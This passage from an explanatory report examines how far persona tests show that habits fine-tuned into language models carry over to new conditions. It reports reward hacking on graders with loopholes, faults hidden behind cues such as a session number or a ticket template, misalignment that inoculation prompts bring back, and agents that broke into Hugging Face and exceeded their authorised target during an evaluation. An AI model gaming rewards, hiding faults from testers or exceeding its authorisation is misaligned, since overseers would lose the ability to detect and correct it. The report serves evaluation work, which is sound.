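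The first stage of the experiment may have taught the model to ignore the mentor prompt, so that training under that prompt was much like training with no prompt. This simpler explanation would still support the claim that habits learned by default spread, but it wouldn't require a hierarchy of personas.

### Keeping the default persona as it was

If habits spread by changing the default persona, developers should be able to contain them by preventing that change. Zhao and colleagues' method, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

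loss = task loss under the training prompt + w × change in answers with no system prompt

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change as how much the probabilities from the model in training differ from those of the original. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty.

When Llama-3.1-8B learned the goblin habit as a helpful assistant, PPR cut mentions of goblins under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%. Under the training prompt, they rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%. PPR's penalty applied only to answers with no system prompt, yet the habits also became rarer when the model played a cyborg or a world-weary detective. This is some of the paper's best evidence that other personas depend on the default persona.

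The researchers then used PPR in reinforcement learning on the coding problems whose grader had a loophole. They compared it with an ordinary penalty, which discourages the model from changing its answers under the training prompt. The table covers four test prompts, and the accuracy figures are averages over them.

| Training method | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
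| No penalty | 44.0% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| Ordinary penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| PPR | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but only PPR kept the improvement in accuracy. That improvement is less than 5 points, measured on 150 problems with three training runs, and some accuracy figures varied by several points between runs. The reduction in cheating is far too large to be due to chance.

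In this experiment, PPR stopped the cheating even under the training prompt, where the goblin habit had survived. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the difference. Fine-tuning on examples teaches a habit directly. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the loophole by chance before the reward can reinforce it, and PPR makes that less likely. The penalty is also largest for answers the original model would rarely have given. That model solved some problems correctly but never cheated, so the penalty falls mostly on cheating.

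PPR has drawbacks. The model in training has to generate extra answers with no system prompt, and the original model has to score them. Raising w lowered accuracy towards that of the ordinary penalty, but even with the smallest w the model still cheated in 7.6% of answers when the prompt described the loophole and encouraged its use. PPR could also confine a habit that the developer wants to spread. If the company taught its agent to run the tests by giving it examples under one customer's persona, PPR would probably keep the habit from spreading to other customers' personas.

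PPR can contain a fault but also make it harder to detect. In the risky financial advice experiment, the model trained under the prompt "The session number is 849172." gave misaligned answers 48.8% of the time under other prompts without PPR. With PPR, that rate fell to 3.3%, but it was 68.8% when the prompt included the session number. The model would therefore appear almost harmless in a persona test that left out the session number.

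### What personas share inside a model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a different method to look for shared structure inside Gemma-3-27B. They offered the model pairs of tasks and used its choices to estimate how strongly it favoured each of 6,000 tasks. Then they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity that predicts these preferences. They did this for the default persona and for six personas described in prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character.

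In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona, the probe predicted the other persona's choices better than similar tastes would explain, which suggests that personas have something in common inside the model. For example, the evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default persona's. But when the researchers applied the default persona's probe to the model's activity as the evil character, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil character's own preferences.

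The probe's direction also affected choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activity on one task and subtracted it from the activity on the other. Swapping which task got the addition and which got the subtraction moved the average chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% across the six prompted personas.

The seven probes had very different weights. The average cosine similarity between them was only 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Gilg and colleagues point out that different weights can pick up the same information, so the probes' predictions are better evidence of sharing than their weights.

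These results support the idea that personas share machinery, but not that they all depend on the default persona. When a probe was fitted to one persona and tested on another, such as the slacker and then the mathematician, its predictions leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was fitted to. If every persona depended on the default, the predictions should have leaned towards the default's preferences. After allowing for the lean towards the fitted persona, the default's preferences ranked only second in explaining what was left, just behind the mathematician's. However, these results concern preferences between tasks, not newly learned habits, so the default might still have a special role when a model learns something new.

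Shared structure could be useful for monitoring. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built probes to detect deception and sycophancy in Llama 3.2-3B. Such probes often fail on new data because they learn incidental features of their training data. The researchers had the model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then found the main directions in which the model's activity differed between the two groups. The default assistant was close to the honest characters.

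They then fitted probes using only the three main directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes did better on the new dataset than probes that used all of the model's activity, but some did worse on the dataset they were fitted to. This shows that differences between characters help to recognise a behaviour in new situations. It doesn't show that a habit taught to one character will spread to another, because the test varied the data and not the persona prompt.

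Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, went further and removed a shared structure during training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same text twice, once after a prompt describing a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Since the text was identical, any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. Across four subject areas, including code and sport, these differences largely followed the same few directions, which he calls a persona subspace.

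After fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to a model that had not been trained on bad advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, and the share of answers that followed this training fell from 90.2% to zero. The intervention may therefore have stopped the misalignment from spreading by keeping the model from learning to act recklessly at all. Nadaf also removed the subspace only while a fully trained model was answering questions. This cut misalignment by about a third, so either much of the behaviour could arise without the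 subspace by then, or removing it at that stage was a weaker intervention.

Nadaf's subspace overlapped with the direction in the model's activity that represents the Assistant. When he kept the overlapping part and removed the rest of the subspace, misalignment was still 0.0%. So a trait can spread from one subject to another through something other than the Assistant direction. His experiment did not test whether the trait would also spread from one persona prompt to another.

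### Small open models and frontier agents

The main positive results come from models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The only larger model in these experiments was Qwen-3.5-122B, which has 122 billion. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a sadistic character into it, they found almost no transfer between that character's probe and the default persona's (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). They suggest that small models may have to represent all their personas in the same space, while larger ones can keep them separate.

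That comparison varied more than model size. The sadist came from fine-tuning, Gemma's personas came from prompts, and the two models have different architectures. Fine-tuning alone doesn't rule out transfer, because probes transferred to 11 fine-tuned characters on Llama-3.1-8B. Isolating the effect of size would require repeating one of these experiments on small and large models from the same family.

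Larger models do show the spread that the theory is meant to explain. The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy persona in OpenAI's models, and Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Neither case shows that a change to the default persona caused the spread. In Zhao and colleagues' small models, the nerdy mentor's goblin habit mostly stayed within that persona, so the theory doesn't obviously predict the spread in OpenAI's models.

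Frontier models also go through far more post-training than the brief fine-tuning in these experiments. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training could teach models behaviour that doesn't come from any character. They did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only an impression. None of the experiments tested an agent using tools over a long task. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold when a conversation or a document, rather than a system prompt, sets the persona.

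Calculating a persona vector or patching activity requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't check the theory on a closed frontier model this way. A company with an open model can measure its training prompt's distance from the default without training anything. But that distance is the same whichever customer persona the agent is later given, so the company still has to run the agent under those personas to find out which customers would get one that skips the tests.

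## What a persona test says about unfamiliar conditions

Suppose the company's coding agent has passed its persona test and runs the code's tests in nearly every job, whichever customer's persona it has. Customers will also use it with programming languages, tools and collaborators that it didn't encounter in training. The company can't test every combination, so it wants to know how far the persona result applies to the untested ones.

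A distribution shift is a systematic difference between training conditions and later conditions. Testing a system under such a shift is called out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation. A persona test is one kind of OOD evaluation, but a new persona is only one of the shifts the agent may face.

| What is new | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Persona | It plays a pirate |
| User | It serves a customer who answers in single words |
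| Subject | It works on medical records instead of online shops |
| Task | It designs a database instead of fixing a bug |
| Tools | It runs in another harness, with different commands |
| Partner | Another company's agent reviews its changes |

A new persona is probably a medium-sized shift from familiar conditions. *Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (Luz de Araujo, 2025) describes an experiment on seven language models that compared 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". The personas changed the models' behaviour substantially more than the rewordings. In Wang and colleagues' games, though, the story around the task mattered far more than the persona. Neither experiment tested a trained habit, so they don't show which shift is most likely to break one.

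A good persona test holds the other conditions fixed, so it provides little evidence about how an agent behaves when they change. For example, a persona test on Python projects would not let the company distinguish between the two invented agents below.

| | Python jobs, ten new personas | JavaScript jobs, default persona |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 88% |
| Agent B | 90% | 4% |

Agent A has learned to run a project's tests before it reports back, while Agent B has learned to run one particular command whenever it sees Python files. The persona result supports the claim that both will probably keep their habits under similar personas on similar jobs. It also rules out the possibility that either habit depends on the wording of the training persona. But only a test with another programming language would reveal that Agent B's habit is tied to Python.

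### Leaving one domain out

Machine-learning researchers have a standard way to test a model under new conditions. They collect data from several domains, such as four hospitals, train the model on three and test it on the fourth, then repeat this, leaving out each hospital in turn. A model that does well every time will probably do well at a fifth hospital of the same kind. The test can't show whether it would work for a new disease, because all four hospitals were treating the same one.

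A test can hold out personas in the same way as hospitals. If the company trained its agent under eight customers' personas, it could train eight versions, each without a different customer's persona, and average their results on the personas they left out. Holding out one fixed set of personas takes less compute because it needs only one training run. In both designs, the result applies to new personas that resemble those in the test, and the jobs are no less familiar than before.

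### Relying on the right cue

A habit should carry over to new conditions if it depends on something that still matters there. Agent A's habit depends on having finished a job, which matters in any programming language, while Agent B's depends on a type of file that happened to be present in training.

A training method called invariant risk minimisation builds on this idea. It treats each set of conditions as an environment and looks for input features for which the same decision rule is best in every environment. The method therefore discourages the model from using a cue that points to the right answer under some personas and the wrong one under others.

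The method can reject a cue only if the cue's usefulness varies between environments. If every environment consists of Python projects, "there are Python files" is an equally good reason to run the command in all of them. The company would have to include projects in other languages to show that this is the wrong cue. Comparing a hundred personas instead of ten would not show it if they all worked on Python projects.

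Using the idea to improve models has also been hard. Luz de Araujo compared invariant risk minimisation and two related methods with simpler remedies on several language tasks. No method was clearly the best, and all of them made less difference than a change in the training data.

His experiments also show that a model can be consistent but perform badly. Some of the tests required only that an answer stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as a different person's name. Models trained on those tests learned to give the same answer to every input, which passed the tests but ruined their performance on the real task. A coding agent could similarly pass a persona test by running software tests in every conversation, even when a customer only asks what a function does. The company should therefore include some jobs in the persona test that give the agent no reason to run software tests.

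### Testing on checks the model hasn't seen

Testers can't directly measure whether a model "recognises hate speech", so they write specifications, which are narrower checks with examples. One specification might require the model to flag an implied insult, and another to accept a sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. A model can learn to pass these checks without getting better at recognising hate speech. Luz de Araujo calls this specification overfitting, and tests for it by training a model on some specifications and testing it on others, a method called cross-specification analysis.

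He and a colleague applied this to HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech detectors. They repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the set, leaving out a different part each time.

| What was new in the test | Result after training on the rest |
|---|---|
| Only the example sentences | Accuracy above 99% |
| The group that the sentence targets | Accuracy up by about 25 points |
| The check | Accuracy up by about 10 points |
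| The whole class of checks, such as all those on negation | No significant change |

The benefit of training shrank as the test became less like the training data. A new target group is most like a new persona, because much of the sentence can stay the same while one description changes. A tester who had tried only new groups would have seen a 25-point gain, and could easily have expected a similar gain for new classes of hate speech.

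The model also got worse at detecting hate speech on two standard datasets, where its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 69.7 to 63.5 and from 71.7 to 66.2. This was partly because HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, a trick for evading filters. After training, the model flagged a harmless message about wanting a scholarship because it was spaced the same way.

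BERT is far smaller than a modern agent. The problem was also partly avoidable. In later experiments on other language tasks, training first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and checks mostly preserved performance on the main task. It also improved results on unseen checks in two of the three tasks.

The same thing could happen if the company finds a persona under which its agent skips the tests and trains the agent on that persona. The company should then retest the agent on ordinary jobs, and on personas and jobs unlike the ones it added to the training.

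### A line between subjects

Mukherjee and colleagues provide the best evidence that results in one condition can predict results in another, but they varied the subject and not the persona prompt.

They used five open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B. Some copies learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. Others learned to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. The researchers varied the training settings so that some copies learned the trait weakly and others strongly, then compared the rates in the training subject with the rates elsewhere. The relationship was approximately

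Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in training subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The intercept α sets the rate in the new subject when the rate in the training subject is 50%, and the slope β sets how quickly the new subject's rate rises with the training subject's. Rates of 0% and 100% have no finite probit value, so the researchers added 0.5 to each count of unsafe answers and 1 to each total. If none of 256 answers is unsafe, the rate becomes 0.5/257, or about 0.2%.

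The slope depended on which layers of the model were trained. For medical training and questions about home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Training every layer gave a slope between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the answers were judged.

To see what the slopes mean, assume an intercept of −0.6 for both, and suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time. The probit of 90% is 1.28. With a slope of 0.63, the prediction for home repairs is −0.6 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.21, which converts back to 58%. With a slope of 0.37, it is −0.6 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.13, or 45%. Other starting rates give these predictions:

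| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe repair advice, slope 0.63 | Unsafe repair advice, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 90% | 58% | 45% |
| 99% | 81% | 60% |

If the intercepts are equal, the lower slope helps only when the trait is common in the training subject. Real intercepts differ, but Mukherjee and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared pairs of training runs with nearly the same rate in the training subject. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the unsafe rate in other subjects by a median of 2 points. When both runs had reached at least 50% in the training subject, the median reduction was 28 points. Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common in the new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained.

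More familiar ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly changed the slope. On the larger Qwen model, changing the penalty on large weights, or training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, changed the slope by at most 0.13. These settings mainly moved a model along the same line, so they reduced unsafe advice in other subjects by making the model learn less unsafe advice overall.

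### How well the line predicts

When the researchers fitted each line to the pooled results of all five models, R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis. This measures how well each line describes the results used to draw it. When they instead fitted each line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was below zero, which means the line predicted the left-out model's results less accurately than that model's own average would have.

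The R² values of 0.67 and 0.94 make the predictions for unsafe advice look worse than they were, because the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. R² compares the errors with how much the rates vary, so it can be very low when a model's rates barely move. In the worst case, OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, R² was −6.81 but the error was 14 points. A prediction of 58% could therefore easily be 10 points off, which is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but too rough to certify that a rare fault is absent.

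The rates also depend on the judge. On the same answers about medicine and home repairs, a judge using the researchers' instructions labelled 25.4% unsafe, while one using Betley and colleagues' stricter definition of misalignment labelled only 4.3%. The relationship was roughly linear with either judge, but testers should not use a line fitted to one judge's rates to make predictions from another's.

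A bigger limit is that each such line applies to a particular pair of subjects, and fitting it requires results from both. The company can use the line to predict how a new model will behave in a subject where it has already tested other models, but not how any model will behave in a subject that nobody has tested.

If rates under different personas also followed lines like these, the company would need a separate line for each pair of training persona and test persona. A single line for all pairs would give very inaccurate predictions, because the goblin habit Zhao and colleagues studied was about equally common under each training prompt but spread widely from some and hardly at all from others.

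### Training good behaviour in one subject

Unsafe advice spreads between subjects, so good behaviour might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote conversations that called for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve subjects. They trained one model by reinforcement learning with these conversations replacing 5% of the usual data, and gave a second model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

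The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and usefulness, and scored 9.1 points higher on average across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

The researchers then narrowed the training to test how far its effects would generalise. A model whose special conversations were all about health outperformed the ordinary model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, which test whether a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly, the score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health evaluations.

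The gain seems to have come from the rewards rather than the conversations. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only answers in which neither model refused.

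The average improvement was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products. That implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups test different things, so the gap may not come from realism alone, but a developer shouldn't expect the full 9.1-point average in practice. Jagadeesh and colleagues also note that many of their evaluations may depend on a shared tendency towards honesty. If so, the evaluations are less unfamiliar to the model than their subjects suggest.

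The study also includes a small persona test, in which the researchers added one of three persona prompts to the start of conversations from five health and mental-health evaluations. The table shows average scores, and higher is better.

| Persona | Ordinary model | Trained on traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |
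| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| Gives disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |

Training helped three to four times as much under the harmful personas as it did without a persona, so a test without personas would have greatly understated the benefit. Because the harmful personas come close to plain instructions to behave badly, the result is better evidence that the model resists such instructions than that it behaves consistently in ordinary roles like a tutor or a sales agent.

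The trained model in this test had practised on all twelve subjects, including health, so it faced a new persona but a familiar subject. The health-only model faced new subjects, but the study reports no persona results for it. The study therefore provides evidence about each shift separately, but not about the two combined.

### What developers test in practice

Developers' broad safety tests often change several conditions at once. Anthropic uses an automated behavioural audit. One model investigates another in simulated situations, and a third scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, the investigator can set the target's system prompt, play the user and make up tool results. Each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was its most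 aligned model so far on this audit.

Such an audit covers many more kinds of shift than a persona test, so it is more likely to find a fault that appears only in an unusual situation. But to isolate the persona's effect, the auditors would have to rerun the same scenarios with only the system prompt changed. The audit also has only about two sessions per scenario.

OpenAI built a test around a new situation after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

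A developer can easily read too much into a zero like that. In a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. This matters because a test that already existed could have influenced the training, which is also the reason for holding out personas.

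### Whether one kind of result predicts another

The company wanted to know whether an agent that keeps its habits under new personas will also keep them with new subjects, tools and partners. Mukherjee and colleagues, Jagadeesh and colleagues, and Luz de Araujo didn't measure this. A direct study would train a habit into many models, measure how much of it each one keeps under new personas and under each of the other shifts, and check whether the models that keep more of it under new personas also keep more under the other shifts. Zhao and colleagues' 120 fine-tuned models would be a good starting point, because their habits range from very narrow to very broad across prompts.

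Another of the researchers' models, trained with PPR on risky financial advice, also gave misaligned answers to general questions, but rarely without the session number in its prompt. A fault can therefore spread to new topics without spreading much to new contexts. We can't infer from this one model how common that is, because the researchers had tried to contain the fault.

Ordinary safety tests also correlate only weakly with one another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and calculated the rank correlation for each pair of evaluations. The average was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one evaluation still poorly predicts its rank on another. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly.

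These weak correlations are compatible with the strong ones between subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a single trait to very different strengths, so the models were easy to tell apart. The OpenAI comparison covered many behaviours in finished models, which probably differed much less. A persona test of a finished agent is more like the OpenAI comparison.

The company therefore has to test the other shifts that matter to its customers. Testing every combination of the six in the table, each either familiar or new, would take 64 sets of runs. A smaller plan uses eight: one with everything familiar, one for each shift alone, and one with everything new. The single-shift sets show which changes make the agent run the tests less often, and the last set shows the effect of all six together. If each shift alone reduced the agent's rate of running the tests to 90% of the original, and the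 losses multiplied, all six together would reduce it to 0.9⁶, or 53%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the shifts may affect one another.

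## How a persona test can give the wrong answer

The company could complete all eight sets of runs and still draw the wrong conclusion about its coding agent. The cause could be too few personas, unrealistic simulated users, or errors that are harder to notice because the results still look valid.

### Faults that need a cue

Suppose a contractor supplies training examples in which an agent skips the tests, and every example uses the same ticket template. The company notices the fault and adds many good examples. The agent then runs the tests under every persona. If none of the jobs in the persona test uses that template, the company can't tell whether the fault is gone or now appears only with the template.

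In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that this happens with far worse behaviour. They tried three common remedies on training data that causes emergent misalignment, such as insecure code. The remedies were mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt that makes the behaviour in the harmful examples seem acceptable.

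The researchers then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue. In the first three rows of the table, the cue was a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was one of several other system prompts.

| Remedy for insecure code | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
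|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | near zero | up to 31% |

Mixing in harmless data hid most of the misalignment when the cue was absent. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the cue, but 25.0% of its answers were misaligned when the cue was present.

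Training on harmless chats afterwards left a rate of misaligned answers about 50 times lower than mixing did, although the paper's abstract groups the two remedies together. With the cue, the rate was 0.41%, which is about 10 misaligned answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs), compared with one in 2,400 without the cue. At that rate, a tester who used the right cue but collected only 100 answers would see no misaligned ones about two times in three, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

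The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip. The problem was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which also gave misaligned answers to some questions unrelated to fish.

None of these cues is a persona, so trying more personas on ordinary questions would not reveal the fault. The test should include the formats, templates and topics of the training data, and the untrained model should go through the same runs. A developer that knows its own data can do this, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that anyone else is unlikely to guess the cue, and that trying every possible cue may be impractical.

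### Inoculation prompting

Developers use inoculation prompting when their training data teaches a fault they don't want the finished model to show. During training, they add a system prompt that requests the fault or says it is allowed, and they remove the prompt afterwards. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, training should change the model's general behaviour less. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in training Claude, and an earlier study by the company found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

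The developer is deliberately making a behaviour narrow. If the method works, a persona test will measure high narrowness, but the model may still misbehave whenever a customer's prompt resembles the training prompt.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already shown that the misalignment is easy to bring back. A model trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" became misaligned again when told "You are evil". The prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also had some effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could also bring the misalignment back. These prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code.

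The cues that bring a persona back are hard to predict. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without an inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Ten other models were trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the persona returned at a substantial rate.

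Results also varied between training runs. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, so testing one copy is a poor guide to which prompts are safe for another. When the inoculation prompt was instead about well-known people of the 20th century, the persona returned only under prompts very close to it. The wording of an inoculation prompt can therefore affect how wide a range of prompts triggers the persona.

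Dubiński and colleagues also qualify one of Betley and colleagues' original findings, that training on insecure code causes no wider misalignment when the users in the examples request the code for a class. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples, then put a classroom note around unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

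The problem may be smaller in production training, partly because models often learn from their own answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the exact inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that were only similar or opposite had no effect. However, Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement in a related experiment.

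The other feature is that training data often includes the model's reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after ordinary training and 3.1% after training on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning included. Training on answers from that reasoning model with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only a small part of the drop. These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how strong the effect is after reinforcement learning.

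Newer methods are meant to narrow the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that may contain the fault, and gives examples known to be clean either a neutral prompt or a variety of harmless ones. On average across six experiments, this reduced leakage of the unwanted trait and preserved more of the wanted one. But in an experiment on poetic style, using a single neutral prompt increased leakage. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses an invented label that ordinary typed text should not be able to reproduce. It worked well on reward hacking, and on a coding benchmark it removed the trigger in two of three models. But on a test of sycophancy, models trained this way agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt.

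A tester who knows the inoculation prompt should try its exact wording, a paraphrase, its opposite and some unrelated prompts that share a few of its words. If the company trains several copies, it should test the one it plans to release.

### Chat results and agent work

Many persona tests use chat questions because they are easy to run and score. One informal experiment shows how much can change when the same models work as agents. It used three open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had fine-tuned them to have characters such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful, so no system prompt described the characters.

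One test used a classifier to identify each model's character from its writing. On chat answers, the classifier's average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the model. The models then worked through a task with simulated tools that ended in sending an email, and the classifier was given only the body of the email. Its score fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, which was still well above the score of about 0.09 expected from guessing.

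The classifier was trained on chat answers, so the drop might have occurred because it was less accurate on emails. To check this, the experimenter removed the agent instructions from the prompt and asked the models to draft an email instead of sending one. Most of the drop came from the agent set-up and a smaller part from the email format, so any loss of accuracy on emails can't be the main explanation.

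Tone should suit the task, so a sarcastic model that writes a sensible business email hasn't necessarily failed. A difference in behaviour between contexts is more serious when it involves safety. Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests.

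A chat test can still serve as a first screen, since a fault that appears there is worth fixing even if it doesn't appear elsewhere. But before relying on a pass, the company should run at least some of the personas in the harness customers will use, with the real tools and the full system prompt.

### Personas that no longer work as intended

If fine-tuning taught the coding agent to ignore its system prompt, it would behave the same whether the prompt told it to be a pirate or a tutor, and retention would be 100%. A manipulation check on the original model would not detect this, because that model followed its personas.

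Training can considerably change the effect of a persona. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* measured the effects of 57 attributes, such as age and attitude to risk, before and after post-training in seven pairs of small open models. After post-training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as strong as before. The change was uneven even within one model. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effects of 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

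Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, looked for damage to personas after harmful fine-tuning. In this study, first published in May and since revised, models played 100 personas and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. The researchers compared four models with copies fine-tuned on insecure code and copies fine-tuned on secure code. They used two measures:

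- Susceptibility is how much the personas differ. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the personas' average answers, then averages over the questions.
- Robustness is how repeatable the answers are. It is 1 divided by the average standard deviation when the same persona answers the same question again.

After training on insecure code, susceptibility rose by an average of 70% and robustness fell by 75%. The personas still had an effect, and differed more than before, but their answers had become more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of answers before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. If one persona's average moves from 2 to 0 and another's from 3 to 5, the gap between them grows from 1 point to 5, although neither gives moderate answers any more. A manipulation check that only measured how much the personas differ would therefore rate the damaged model above the original.

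Much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself, since robustness also fell by an average of 60% in the copies trained on secure code. Robustness is the inverse of the standard deviation, so a 60% fall makes the standard deviation 2.5 times as large and a 75% fall makes it four times as large. To keep the run-to-run error unchanged, a tester would need about 6 times as many runs per persona in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. These multiples come from tests at a temperature of 0.1, where the original models hardly varied, so they may be smaller at ordinary settings. Even so, a company shouldn't use a pilot on the original model to decide how many runs the fine-tuned one needs.

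Costa and Vicente rule out the explanation that GPT-4o's copies could no longer follow the questionnaire's instructions, because all of them answered a plain lookup task perfectly. The evidence that the model's internal representation of personas collapsed is weaker. In Qwen3-235B, the number of directions along which personas effectively varied was 10.5% lower at the final layer after training on insecure code. But averaged over all 94 layers, the change was only about half a percentage point greater than after training on secure code, and the comparison used one training run of each kind.

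A persona can also lose its effect when it is part of a longer prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* found that single traits kept only 2% to 10% of their effect when placed inside full character profiles. The models tested had no post-training, but the result is a good reason to test a persona inside the complete prompt a customer would use.

After each round of training, the company should repeat the manipulation check with the same personas and jobs. For the terse persona, it would check that the difference in message length is about as large as before training and appears in nearly every run.

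### Models that describe themselves wrongly

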